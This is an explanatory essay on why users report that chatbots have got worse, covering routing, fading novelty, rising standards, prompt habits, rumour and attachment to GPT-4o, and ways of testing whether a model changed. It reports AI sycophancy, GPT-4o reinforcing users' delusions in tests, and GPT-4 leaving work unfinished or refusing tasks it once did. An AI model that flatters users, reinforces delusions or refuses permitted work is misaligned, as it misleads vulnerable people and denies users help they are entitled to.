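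### Signs of a switch

Routing usually produces an abrupt change from one reply to the next, even on a day when the company has released nothing. A new version of a model can also arrive overnight, but it should affect everyone who uses it, whatever the subject. Routing tends to depend on the topic, a usage limit or the user's account. The change is also reversible, because the first model can return when the topic changes or the limit resets.

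The strongest evidence about routing is metadata, the information a service records about an answer, such as the model name in a log or on a label beside the reply. It can also distinguish routing from serving faults such as Anthropic's wrongly configured servers, where the model name would have been correct. But outsiders have to trust the provider to record the name accurately.

Users can also test for routing when a service lets them choose a model or mode. Someone who gets a poor answer in ChatGPT's Auto mode can ask the same question several times each in Auto and Thinking, since answers vary from one sample to the next. If the Thinking answers are consistently better, the router's choice probably explains much of the complaint.

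A change tied to an account can occur while the same model is answering. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Two users can therefore get different treatment even when the model field in their logs is the same.

### Why the other model behaves differently

Knowing that a different model answered doesn't explain why that model behaves as it does. In the Codex case the reason is fairly simple, since GPT-5.2 was older and less capable in at least one field. The change in tone that GPT-4o's users noticed was partly intended, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond differently to people who relied on it emotionally. If that training also made the model colder in ordinary conversation, where no reward favoured coldness, trait coupling could explain the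 rest of the change, and the router would only determine when users encountered it.

The second model may also have changed. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and 97% of the October version's answers met the company's standard, compared with 50% of the August version's. A user whose emotional messages went to GPT-5 throughout that autumn could therefore have noticed a large change in its answers even if the routing stayed the same.

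## Novelty, habit and expectation: the users changed

Training, settings, faults and routing all change the answers users receive, but users may also come to think less of answers that haven't changed. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product at the time, suggested this on Twitter on July 13, 2023, after weeks of complaints that GPT-4 had got worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* quotes him: "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before." A week later, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were "seeing more of the flaws now that the novelty has worn off".

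Welinder said that OpenAI made each new version of GPT-4 smarter than the previous one, so by his own account users were judging a model that kept changing. The stricter view is that people can sincerely report a decline even when the company has changed nothing. This could happen in several ways, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Novelty

In several experiments, people's enthusiasm for a chatbot faded within weeks. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes an 18-day field experiment in which some users of a chat platform got an AI with a "relational" persona. The persona increased users' total session time by 9.3% during the first six days, but by only 2.6% during the last six. The persona's effect on the number of sessions grew over the same period, so these users had not simply lost interest.

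Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide stronger evidence because they kept the models fixed. They steered Llama-3.1-70B to create warmer and colder versions, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm models fell by about 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19.

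A friendly chatbot can therefore lose some of its appeal in a month even if its weights and settings stay the same. But people also came to like the cold models more, so familiarity doesn't always make a model seem worse. People rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout the month. Fading novelty looks like a decent explanation for complaints that a model has lost its charm, but a poor one for complaints that it can no longer write working code.

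Other studies found similar declines but are harder to interpret. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), people used a nutrition chatbot less and less over seven weeks, whichever version they had. They may have become bored, or they may have learned what they needed. *Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week trial of an exercise app. Usability ratings fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale among people whose version included a chat with a language model, and by 4.7 points among the others. The researchers mention novelty, but think the groups probably differed because an unpredictable chatbot is hard to build into an app.

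In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), people became less engaged over two weeks when a chatbot led the exercises and more engaged when a robot did. People also lost interest in chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Croes and Antheunis found in 2021 that people liked a chatbot less after seven short conversations over three weeks, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

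### Old faults and higher standards

Users can also start noticing more faults, which is different from getting bored. A language model may always have made up the occasional book title, but a new user who doesn't know the subject won't notice. After catching one false title, the same user starts checking the others. The model now seems unreliable, although its error rate is the same as in the first week.

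Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, partly support this. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same unchanged pairs of models in the same month and found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to call both answers bad. Individual voters also became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. The rise was still 1.50 points a month after adjusting for the number of earlier votes, so practice on the website explains only a small part of it.

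New voters' behaviour suggests that expectations had risen more generally. For a given pair, people's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. These voters had had no time to tire of the website. Many had presumably used better chatbots elsewhere and judged the answers by that standard, although the data don't record which ones.

By August 2024 the models on the website had improved so much that a typical one would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time, up from 19.4% at the start. If a company leaves a model unchanged while its competitors improve, it should therefore expect its users to become less satisfied, and some to say that the model has got worse.

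### Harder requests

Users may also ask for more as they learn what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which this makes a better model look worse. A hundred people ask each of two models to write a routine email. Those who get an unusable answer give up, those who get a usable but generic one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult, such as a message about their concerns over the team's direction.

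| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable answers to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests in the second round | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 | 80 |
| Usable answers in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The better model is at least as good at both easy and hard requests, but it fails more often in the second round because its excellent first answers encouraged people to try harder ones. For the same reason, an upgrade could seem worse than the model it replaced.

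Data from real users give this explanation less support. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds less often on more complex tasks, so harder requests should produce more failures. But in March 2026 Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier brought harder tasks than newer users and still succeeded more often. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 points more likely on the same kinds of task. Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded. The data also exclude people who had given up on Claude, which probably makes experience look more beneficial than it is.

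Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Over six months, users as a group moved towards more complex tasks, mainly because newcomers differed from earlier users. Individuals barely changed their habits, and their messages became only 6% to 10% more complex. Most people therefore don't seem to move to harder requests fast enough to explain a sudden wave of complaints. OpenAI's 2025 finding that Codex sessions were getting longer suggests that heavy users with growing projects may be different.

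### Prompts written for an older model

People learn by trial and error how to word requests for a particular model, and the next version may respond best to different wording. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for image generators. They asked people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by writing at least ten prompts, and offered a bonus to the best 20%. Each of the 1,893 participants in the final sample used DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts.

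The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, they later ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. If *Q*(*m*, *p*) is the average score when model *m* receives prompts written for model *p*, the whole improvement splits into two parts:

*Q*(3, 3) − *Q*(2, 2) = [*Q*(3, 2) − *Q*(2, 2)] + [*Q*(3, 3) − *Q*(3, 2)]

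0.0164 ≈ 0.0084 + 0.0079

The better model alone accounted for 0.0084 of the improvement, or about 51%. Nearly all the rest came from people changing their prompts to suit it, mostly by adding detail. DALL-E 3 users' prompts were 24% longer on average.

Someone who keeps old prompting habits after an upgrade may therefore get only half the benefit and find the new model disappointing. The old prompts still worked better on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, so this isn't a decline. The experiment covered only one upgrade of an image generator. Jahani and colleagues cite other work suggesting that a prompt can fail completely on a newer version, which would fit users' complaints better. GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, but that was a real loss of quality caused by the company's system, not by users' habits.

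Prompting habits seem to last. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that the words people used in their first five sessions with a chatbot predicted the words they used later, even after allowing for differences between users. Old habits can also hide improvements. Li points out that people who have learned not to ask for something the old model did badly may never discover that the new one does it well.

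### Chance and rumour

Some people will have a bad week with any model, because answers vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 1 in 1,000 of them has a bad run purely by chance. Both numbers are invented. Then

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,200,000

people have a sincere complaint that week, although the model is the same as before. A rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't far-fetched. If a model fails on one request in ten, someone who makes 20 requests in a week has about a 1 in 400 chance of at least seven failures.

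Rumour can affect how many of these people complain in public. Suppose that in an ordinary week one in 1,000 of them posts a complaint, which makes 1,200 posts. If talk of the model's decline raises that to one in 100, there will be 12,000 posts, a tenfold increase with no change in the number of bad answers. People whose week went unusually well have little reason to post about it.

In July 2023, users who had read about the complaints had an explanation ready when they got a poor answer. Business Insider had reported on the complaints before Welinder's tweet (*OpenAI executive says the company hasn't 'made GPT-4 dumber'*, 2023), and by the next week DW, Germany's international broadcaster, was covering claims that ChatGPT's training was making it less intelligent. Welinder also asked people to reply with examples of answers that had got worse. This was a sensible way to find faults, but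 it couldn't show how common they were, because people had little reason to send him answers that had improved.

Only weak evidence suggests that rumours change how people judge the answers themselves. Chen and colleagues found signs that votes on different pairs of models became harsher or milder together in particular weeks. Allowing for these shared swings more than doubled the uncertainty of their main estimate. News about AI could cause such swings, but so could a temporary change to the website.

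### The lazy GPT-4 of December 2023

In late 2023 many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It would write part of a program and leave the rest to the user, or refuse a task it had previously done. In early December OpenAI replied on X that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness wasn't intentional.

This could mean that the users had changed, but OpenAI had updated the model only about a month earlier. If the November version was lazier, users may have needed a few weeks to notice, compare experiences and start complaining in large numbers.

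A stranger explanation became known as the winter-break hypothesis. People do less work in December, so a model trained on their writing might have learned to do less when its system prompt gave a December date. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this through the API by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a May date and with a December date. He found that the December answers were shorter by a statistically significant amount.

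Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of the answers didn't follow the normal distribution that Lynch's test assumed, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* He ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. This result is more damaging than his objection about the distribution, because Lynch's kind of test usually works well enough with a large sample even when the data aren't normally distributed. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* says that others had reproduced Lynch's result, while CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble doing so. An effect that only some people can reproduce is probably small or absent, and couldn't explain a wave of complaints about unfinished work.

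Even if Lynch had been right, the cause would have been the date in the system prompt, which is part of the serving configuration, rather than a change in the users.

In late January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo and said it should leave fewer tasks unfinished. In early February, Fortune (2024) reported Sam Altman's claim that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. A company is unlikely to train a model to fix a fault its users only imagined, so at least some of the complaints were probably accurate. But the new release doesn't show when the laziness began or whether it increased in autumn 2023. James Zou, one of the researchers who had measured changes in GPT-4 earlier in 2023, told CIO Dive that the reports of laziness resembled those changes.

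### A convenient explanation

Critics can fairly object that companies have used this view to dismiss users who were right. After Welinder's tweet, Business Insider wrote that the customer was apparently wrong this time. Six days later, Digital Trends notes, researchers published measurements showing that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. The next day, according to DailyAI, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its June version of GPT-4 might have got worse at some tasks even though most measurements had improved. Claude's users also noticed serving faults in 2025 and 2026 before Anthropic identified them.

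The explanation that users changed is convenient for a company because users can hardly refute it. They don't have the weights or the server logs, and few of them saved the model's old answers. The explanation also lets the company dismiss heavy users as fussy because they know the model well, when that knowledge is evidence in their favor.

Despite these cases, the Arena votes are good evidence that users do change. But a company should not offer this explanation without showing that the model and its settings stayed the same. Welinder didn't show this, although he promised to investigate examples and conceded that one was a bug. Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse but still criticised OpenAI for its lack of release notes, arguing that nobody could build dependable software on a system that changed without explanation.

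### Signs that the users changed

If the users have changed and the model hasn't, people should complain more the longer they have used it. People who joined in January should become dissatisfied before people who joined in June, whereas a serving fault would affect both groups on the same day. The rise in complaints should not line up with a release date. The apparent decline should disappear when people compare old and new answers to the same questions without knowing which is which.

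In the Arena results, newcomers were harsher from their first vote, so dissatisfaction can rise over calendar time as well as with each person's experience. Old prompting habits also differ in timing, because they start causing problems when a new version arrives. To test for this, users can rewrite their prompts for the new model and see whether the results recover.

The result of a blind test also depends on whether users are asked to compare answers or to judge whether they are good enough. From January to August 2024, the share of Arena voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start. If the same model wrote March's answers and today's, a user whose standards have risen should show no consistent preference between them, but may well say that neither is good enough.

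Posts on Reddit fit these predictions only in part. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed discussions of chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025 and found nearly twice as many negative posts as positive ones. Opinion of OpenAI's models worsened steadily over the roughly 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as expected if novelty fades and standards rise. But OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times in those months, so changes to the model may explain part of the decline. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts jumped by 10.3 percentage points, which gradual disillusionment can't explain. Opinion of Anthropic's models improved over two years, with the share of negative posts falling from 49% to 27%, so growing familiarity doesn't inevitably make people more critical.

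## Attachment to a familiar persona

A user may complain about a new model, even a better one, simply because it isn't the old one. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year knows how it jokes, how it opens an answer and how it responds to bad news. That user loses something familiar when the company replaces the model. On this view, many of the people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o missed its particular manner and resented having had no say in the decision.

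### The loss of GPT-4o

Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT. The run ended on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and about a day later OpenAI announced it would bring the model back as an option for paying users.

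From September, ChatGPT sometimes passed their emotional messages to another model, so these users didn't get back quite what they had lost. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13. Four days later it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version that ChatGPT had used. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that version, and the newest GPT-4o snapshot available in August 2026 was from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't test the model that people were trying to keep.

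### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two coders read every post and found that about 27% expressed a relationship with GPT-4o, for example by calling it a friend or a source of comfort. About 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

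The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) received the code for productivity and automation. To reach 13%, Lai seems to have added posts coded for "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected and understood. Still, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose loss was mainly professional, such as a broken workflow.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. More than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's ten codes. People who join a hashtag campaign are also unlikely to be typical ChatGPT users. They write for an audience, which may make their grief or outrage sound stronger.

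Wu studied the movement over a longer period, gathering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, the two largest groups were about OpenAI's response and trust in the company (15.3%) and experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. About 40% gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing a change to it, and a post could count towards two reasons.

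| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Manner and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

These reasons overlap heavily. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's manner or answers, 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship. People who say they miss a friend often also say that the replacement behaves differently, which is a claim about the model that could be true or false.

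GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into Wu's categories. Wu has so far checked its coding of reasons, but not of themes. In a sample of 200 posts, a human coder agreed moderately well with the majority vote of five models (Cohen's κ ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the main reasons, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared how well the models performed. Ambiguous posts went into the category with the stronger emotional tone, so the attachment figures may be a little high. GPT-5-Thinking was the second coder, and Naito settled disagreements.

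OpenAI made the same switch in both languages, so the twofold difference suggests that complaints depend partly on who is complaining. Naito attributes the difference to culture, specifically a stronger sense in Japan that the self depends on relationships, but the posts aren't enough to establish that. GPT-5's manner may also have differed more from GPT-4o's in Japanese than in English, which Naito didn't test.

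### Having no choice

Psychologists call people's tendency to resist having a freedom taken away reactance. Lai looked for it in the protest by using word lists to find posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that appealed to rights, consent or users' control. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made such an appeal, compared with 14.9% of the others. Language about grief and friendship showed no clear link with mentions of a loss of choice.

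The link was strongest in posts that used coercive words such as "forced". Of these, 51.6% also appealed to rights, but that is only 16 of 31 posts. Posts that plainly said users couldn't choose, without coercive words, appealed to rights no more often than the rest (14.6%).

Part of the result may come from overlapping vocabulary. "Removed without consent" is one of Lai's examples of coercive wording, and "consent" is also an example of the language of rights. The word lists found only about a tenth of the posts that human coders thought mentioned a loss of choice. These were the bluntest posts, and their writers may also have been the most likely to talk about rights. Lai presents the link as an association, and it is fairly weak evidence that the loss of choice caused the protest.

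GPT-4o disappeared without warning in August 2025, but users had about two weeks' notice before its removal in February 2026. Wu nevertheless found more posts around the February retirement than in August. This suggests that surprise was not the main cause of the anger, although the comparison is rough because the February removal was final and the campaign had an organised following by then. Warning may still make a loss easier to bear. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than those whose conversation stopped suddenly. The difference was larger among people with stronger attachments.

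Notifying users of a change doesn't give them a choice, however. A company could test the effect of choice by giving everyone a new default model and leaving the old one available to a random half of its users. If having no choice drives complaints, users who can still use the old model should complain less about the new one, even if they never switch back.

### Replika and Soulmate

Similar grief had followed changes to companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. In February 2023 the company behind Replika disabled erotic role-play over concerns that children might be exposed to it. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that paying users reacted with anger and grief, and that the company later restored some of these features for them. Users could still access their companion in the app, but *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) notes that some concluded it was no longer the same entity.

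Soulmate, another companion app, shut down. Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 of its users around that time. According to Lai, the users described the shutdown as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, which made sense if they thought its personality could move. In many #Keep4o posts, users treated GPT-4o as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so for them, moving to another company would not have brought the companion back.

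The Soulmate case is clearer evidence of attachment than the GPT-4o case. The company didn't replace the companions with a worse model, so the users' grief can't really have been a complaint about a replacement's quality. Replika's users were also attached and grieving, but they were accurately reporting a change in its behaviour that anyone could verify.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about Replika's update with posts about the switch to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but the Replika posts contained more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion entirely. In a related study, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their AI companion more than that of a favourite app, brand or car, but they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by it. Of the losses they were asked about, they expected to mourn only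 a pet's more. This supports a distinction between losing a relationship and being let down by a product, although the users were predicting their feelings and their app was designed for companionship.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many #Keep4o users said that GPT-4o's successors were cold and had lost its empathy. To test this, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family.

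They wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. Each contained ten messages from an imaginary user, who might be grieving, having panic attacks or falling in love with the chatbot. Every model received the same messages regardless of its earlier answers, and ran through each scenario five times. This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 answers. EmpathyC, an automated system that uses a language model as a judge, scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

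| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the three models did not differ. The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. In the mental health scenarios alone, they were statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), but the newer models scored higher, by about a tenth of a point.

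The newer models detected crises more reliably. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection averaged 3.6 on the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The newer models scored lower on advice safety, which measures whether a model avoids harmful advice and leaves professional questions to professionals. In the scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

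Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable and sometimes gave unusually moving answers. People tend to remember the most intense moments of an experience, so a consistently good model might seem mechanical by comparison.

This explanation is ingenious but has little support. The clearest difference in variability was in crisis detection, which most users would not experience as warmth. On empathy, the spread of scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and some of that spread comes from differences between scenarios. It was 0.81 for o4-mini, yet no comparable movement formed to save that model. Keeman and Keeman answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation. That may be true, but it would mean that familiarity explains much of what variability was supposed to explain.

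### Testing the null result

The empathy result is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The scores were close to the top of the scale, with a median of 9 for all three models. A judge that gives nearly every competent, kind answer a 9 will miss a difference that matters to users. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that the models are the same.

EmpathyC's reliability as a judge is uncertain. Nobody had yet checked its scores against independent human experts, and the paper discloses that its first author founded Keido Labs, which makes EmpathyC. EmpathyC scores answers on attunement, validation and reflection of the user's feelings, but an answer can contain all three and still sound impersonal.

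All three models also received a system prompt, which Keeman and Keeman call minimal, that told them to "be warm, helpful, and honest" about their limitations. If users were complaining that a model was cold by default, an instruction to be warm could remove much of the difference they had noticed.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. GPT-5-mini wasn't the main model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and the people who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 were paying subscribers with access to larger models. The GPT-4o that Keeman and Keeman tested may also differ from the one people had been using. If it was a dated snapshot, it can't have been the later version in ChatGPT.

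They also tested the models through the API, where behaviour can differ from the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two and found that the gap varied between models. For Gemini 3 Flash, one measure of moral sycophancy was 10% through one route and 20.9% through the other, even with the API's sampling at its least random setting. Models ranked through the API might therefore rank differently in the app.

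*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5, tested through the API in August 2025, showed about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour in conversations about delusions. By October the balance had reversed. The name "GPT-5" can therefore refer to models that behave quite differently at different times.

Taken at face value, Keeman and Keeman's results still show a change, because GPT-5-mini engaged more readily with requests for advice. A user who only wanted somebody to listen might well have called that cold.

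Other evidence suggests that the larger models' manner had changed in the same way. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, another older OpenAI model, in 30 emotional scenarios. GPT-5 more often treated what the user disclosed as a problem to solve, even when the user had said they didn't want that. GPT-4.1 kept listening and offered to stay. The sample is small and doesn't include GPT-4o, but the difference is close to what the protesters described, and a general empathy score could easily miss it.

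### When attached users are right

Attachment explains well why some complaints were so intense. If two people get the same slightly brisker answer, the one who has confided in GPT-4o for a year is more likely to call it a bereavement. In the Reddit comparison of Replika and GPT-5, posts from people who described a chatbot as a partner were more likely to show poor mental health and a longing to restore the chatbot. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress and grief rose immediately afterwards in the affected communities.

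But people usually become attached to real features of a model, and those features can change. OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 less effusive and reduced its use of emojis. VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o* reports that the company had also cut sycophantic answers from 14.5% to under 6%. After the backlash, OpenAI promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Independent tests also showed a change in manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 in the chat app was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and more likely to push back, although it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Users who missed the flattery had therefore noticed a real change, even if OpenAI was right to make it.

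Attachment could also make people better at noticing changes, because they know the old manner well, or it could make them see changes that aren't there. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In 22% of the community's discussions of models, users reported that a companion's personality had drifted although the model version had stayed the same. Some of these reports may be accurate, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without changing its name. Others may reflect ordinary variation between answers, which a worried partner is likely to study closely. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible could get trapped in repeated attempts to fix their companion. Each attempt gives them more answers in which to look for the old personality.

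### GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the names hidden

A blind comparison can distinguish attachment to a model's name from attachment to the way it talks. Former GPT-4o users would talk to both models without being told which was which, then say which they preferred and which they thought was GPT-4o.

| Recognises GPT-4o | Prefers GPT-4o | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The manner differs, and the user likes the old one |
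| Yes | No | The manner differs, but the complaint rests on something else, such as the lost choice |
| No | Yes | The user prefers the old answers without recognising their source |
| No | No | The name, the shared history or the lost choice matters more than the answers |

One person's result could be luck, so each participant would need to make many comparisons. Another group could see the same answers with the names shown, to measure how much the name affects their judgments.

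The best available comparison comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations about topics such as life advice and everyday frustrations. In each conversation, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest both answered through the API under random labels. Participants preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

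The margin is small, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference for GPT-4o. The percentages correspond to about 408 conversations in favor of GPT-4o and 366 against. If raters had no real preference and each conversation were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about √774 ≈ 28. The actual gap of about 42 is 1.5 times that, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

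The raters saw a much clearer difference in manner. They marked GPT-4o as having some problem with sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. They also found GPT-4o less robotic, although they found more than half of each model's answers robotic in some way. One rater objected that GPT-5 had answered a sensitive message with bulleted solutions. The models' personalities did differ, but raters who didn't know which model was which were almost evenly divided over which was better. That fits the view that users felt a real but modest difference as a loss because they were attached to GPT-4o.

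An informal test pointed slightly the other way. In August 2025 an anonymous developer built a website where visitors chose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Posting was voluntary, so this is weak evidence about users in general. The developer had also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". That instruction probably removed some of the manner that people missed, but the need for it suggests that the two models were easy to tell apart.

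Neither comparison set out to recruit people who were attached to GPT-4o, or gave the models the memories and long conversations that had made it seem like a particular companion. A proper test would do both and let each conversation run for days. Only OpenAI could now run that test, because it has withdrawn the version that people used in ChatGPT.

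## Did the model change at all?

Before asking why a model seems to have changed, it helps to find out whether the change was in the weights, the system around them, or the users. Trait coupling and new reward signals change the weights, while settings, faults and routing change only the surrounding system. If only the users changed, the same prompt under the same settings should still produce the same range of answers. Users' attachment to a model is compatible with all three, because people can grieve over a real or imagined change.

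### The model name in the response

When a program calls a model through an API, the response usually includes the name of the model that wrote it. That name is easy to compare with the one requested, and a mismatch is good evidence of routing. The Codex subscriber used this check in February 2026 to discover that GPT-5.2 was answering.

A match between the requested and returned model names doesn't rule out every change. The name can stay the same when a provider changes the system prompt, the numerical precision or the hardware, and an alias can stay the same when the weights change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, logged both names for about 227,000 calls to models from five providers, and they matched every time. Between Facchini's two rounds of calls, on October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini knew this from Google's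 documentation and requested the newer model by name. A developer who hadn't read the documentation could have kept requesting 3.7 and received 3.8.

The name also has to be saved at the time. Facchini's program hadn't stored it during an earlier round in September 2025, and a year later OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far.

### The app and the API

A decline that appears in the app but not in the API, as with Claude Code in spring 2026, probably comes from the app. Comparing the two on a single day is not enough to identify a decline, because they can differ even when nothing has changed recently.

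In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and others compared ChatGPT's website with the API aliases that OpenAI says point to the website's models. They held the same 14 conversations on both, with another language model playing a user prone to mania, conspiracy theories or other odd ideas. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Research assistants marked behaviours such as flattering the user, reinforcing a delusion or suggesting professional help, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

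| Average total strength per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Desirable behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. GPT-5 seemed slightly better there, but there were so few conversations that the difference could be chance. The gap for GPT-4o shrank over the conversation and had closed after about 15 turns, so a test with single questions would have been misleading about long chats. *Dual Standards* (2026) found that the ChatGPT and Gemini websites moderated answers to sensitive statements more than the APIs did.

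The useful evidence is therefore a change in the gap between the app and the API, so the tester needs earlier results from both. The tester also has to keep personal history out of the app, which is why Kirgis and his colleagues opened new accounts and used temporary chats. Even a careful comparison misses faults that affect both the app and the API, such as the ones Anthropic had in August 2025.

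### Old and new snapshots

Someone can test the weights more directly by sending the same prompts to an old and a new snapshot under identical settings. Running both on the same day is best, because any temporary problem with the provider's servers could then affect both.

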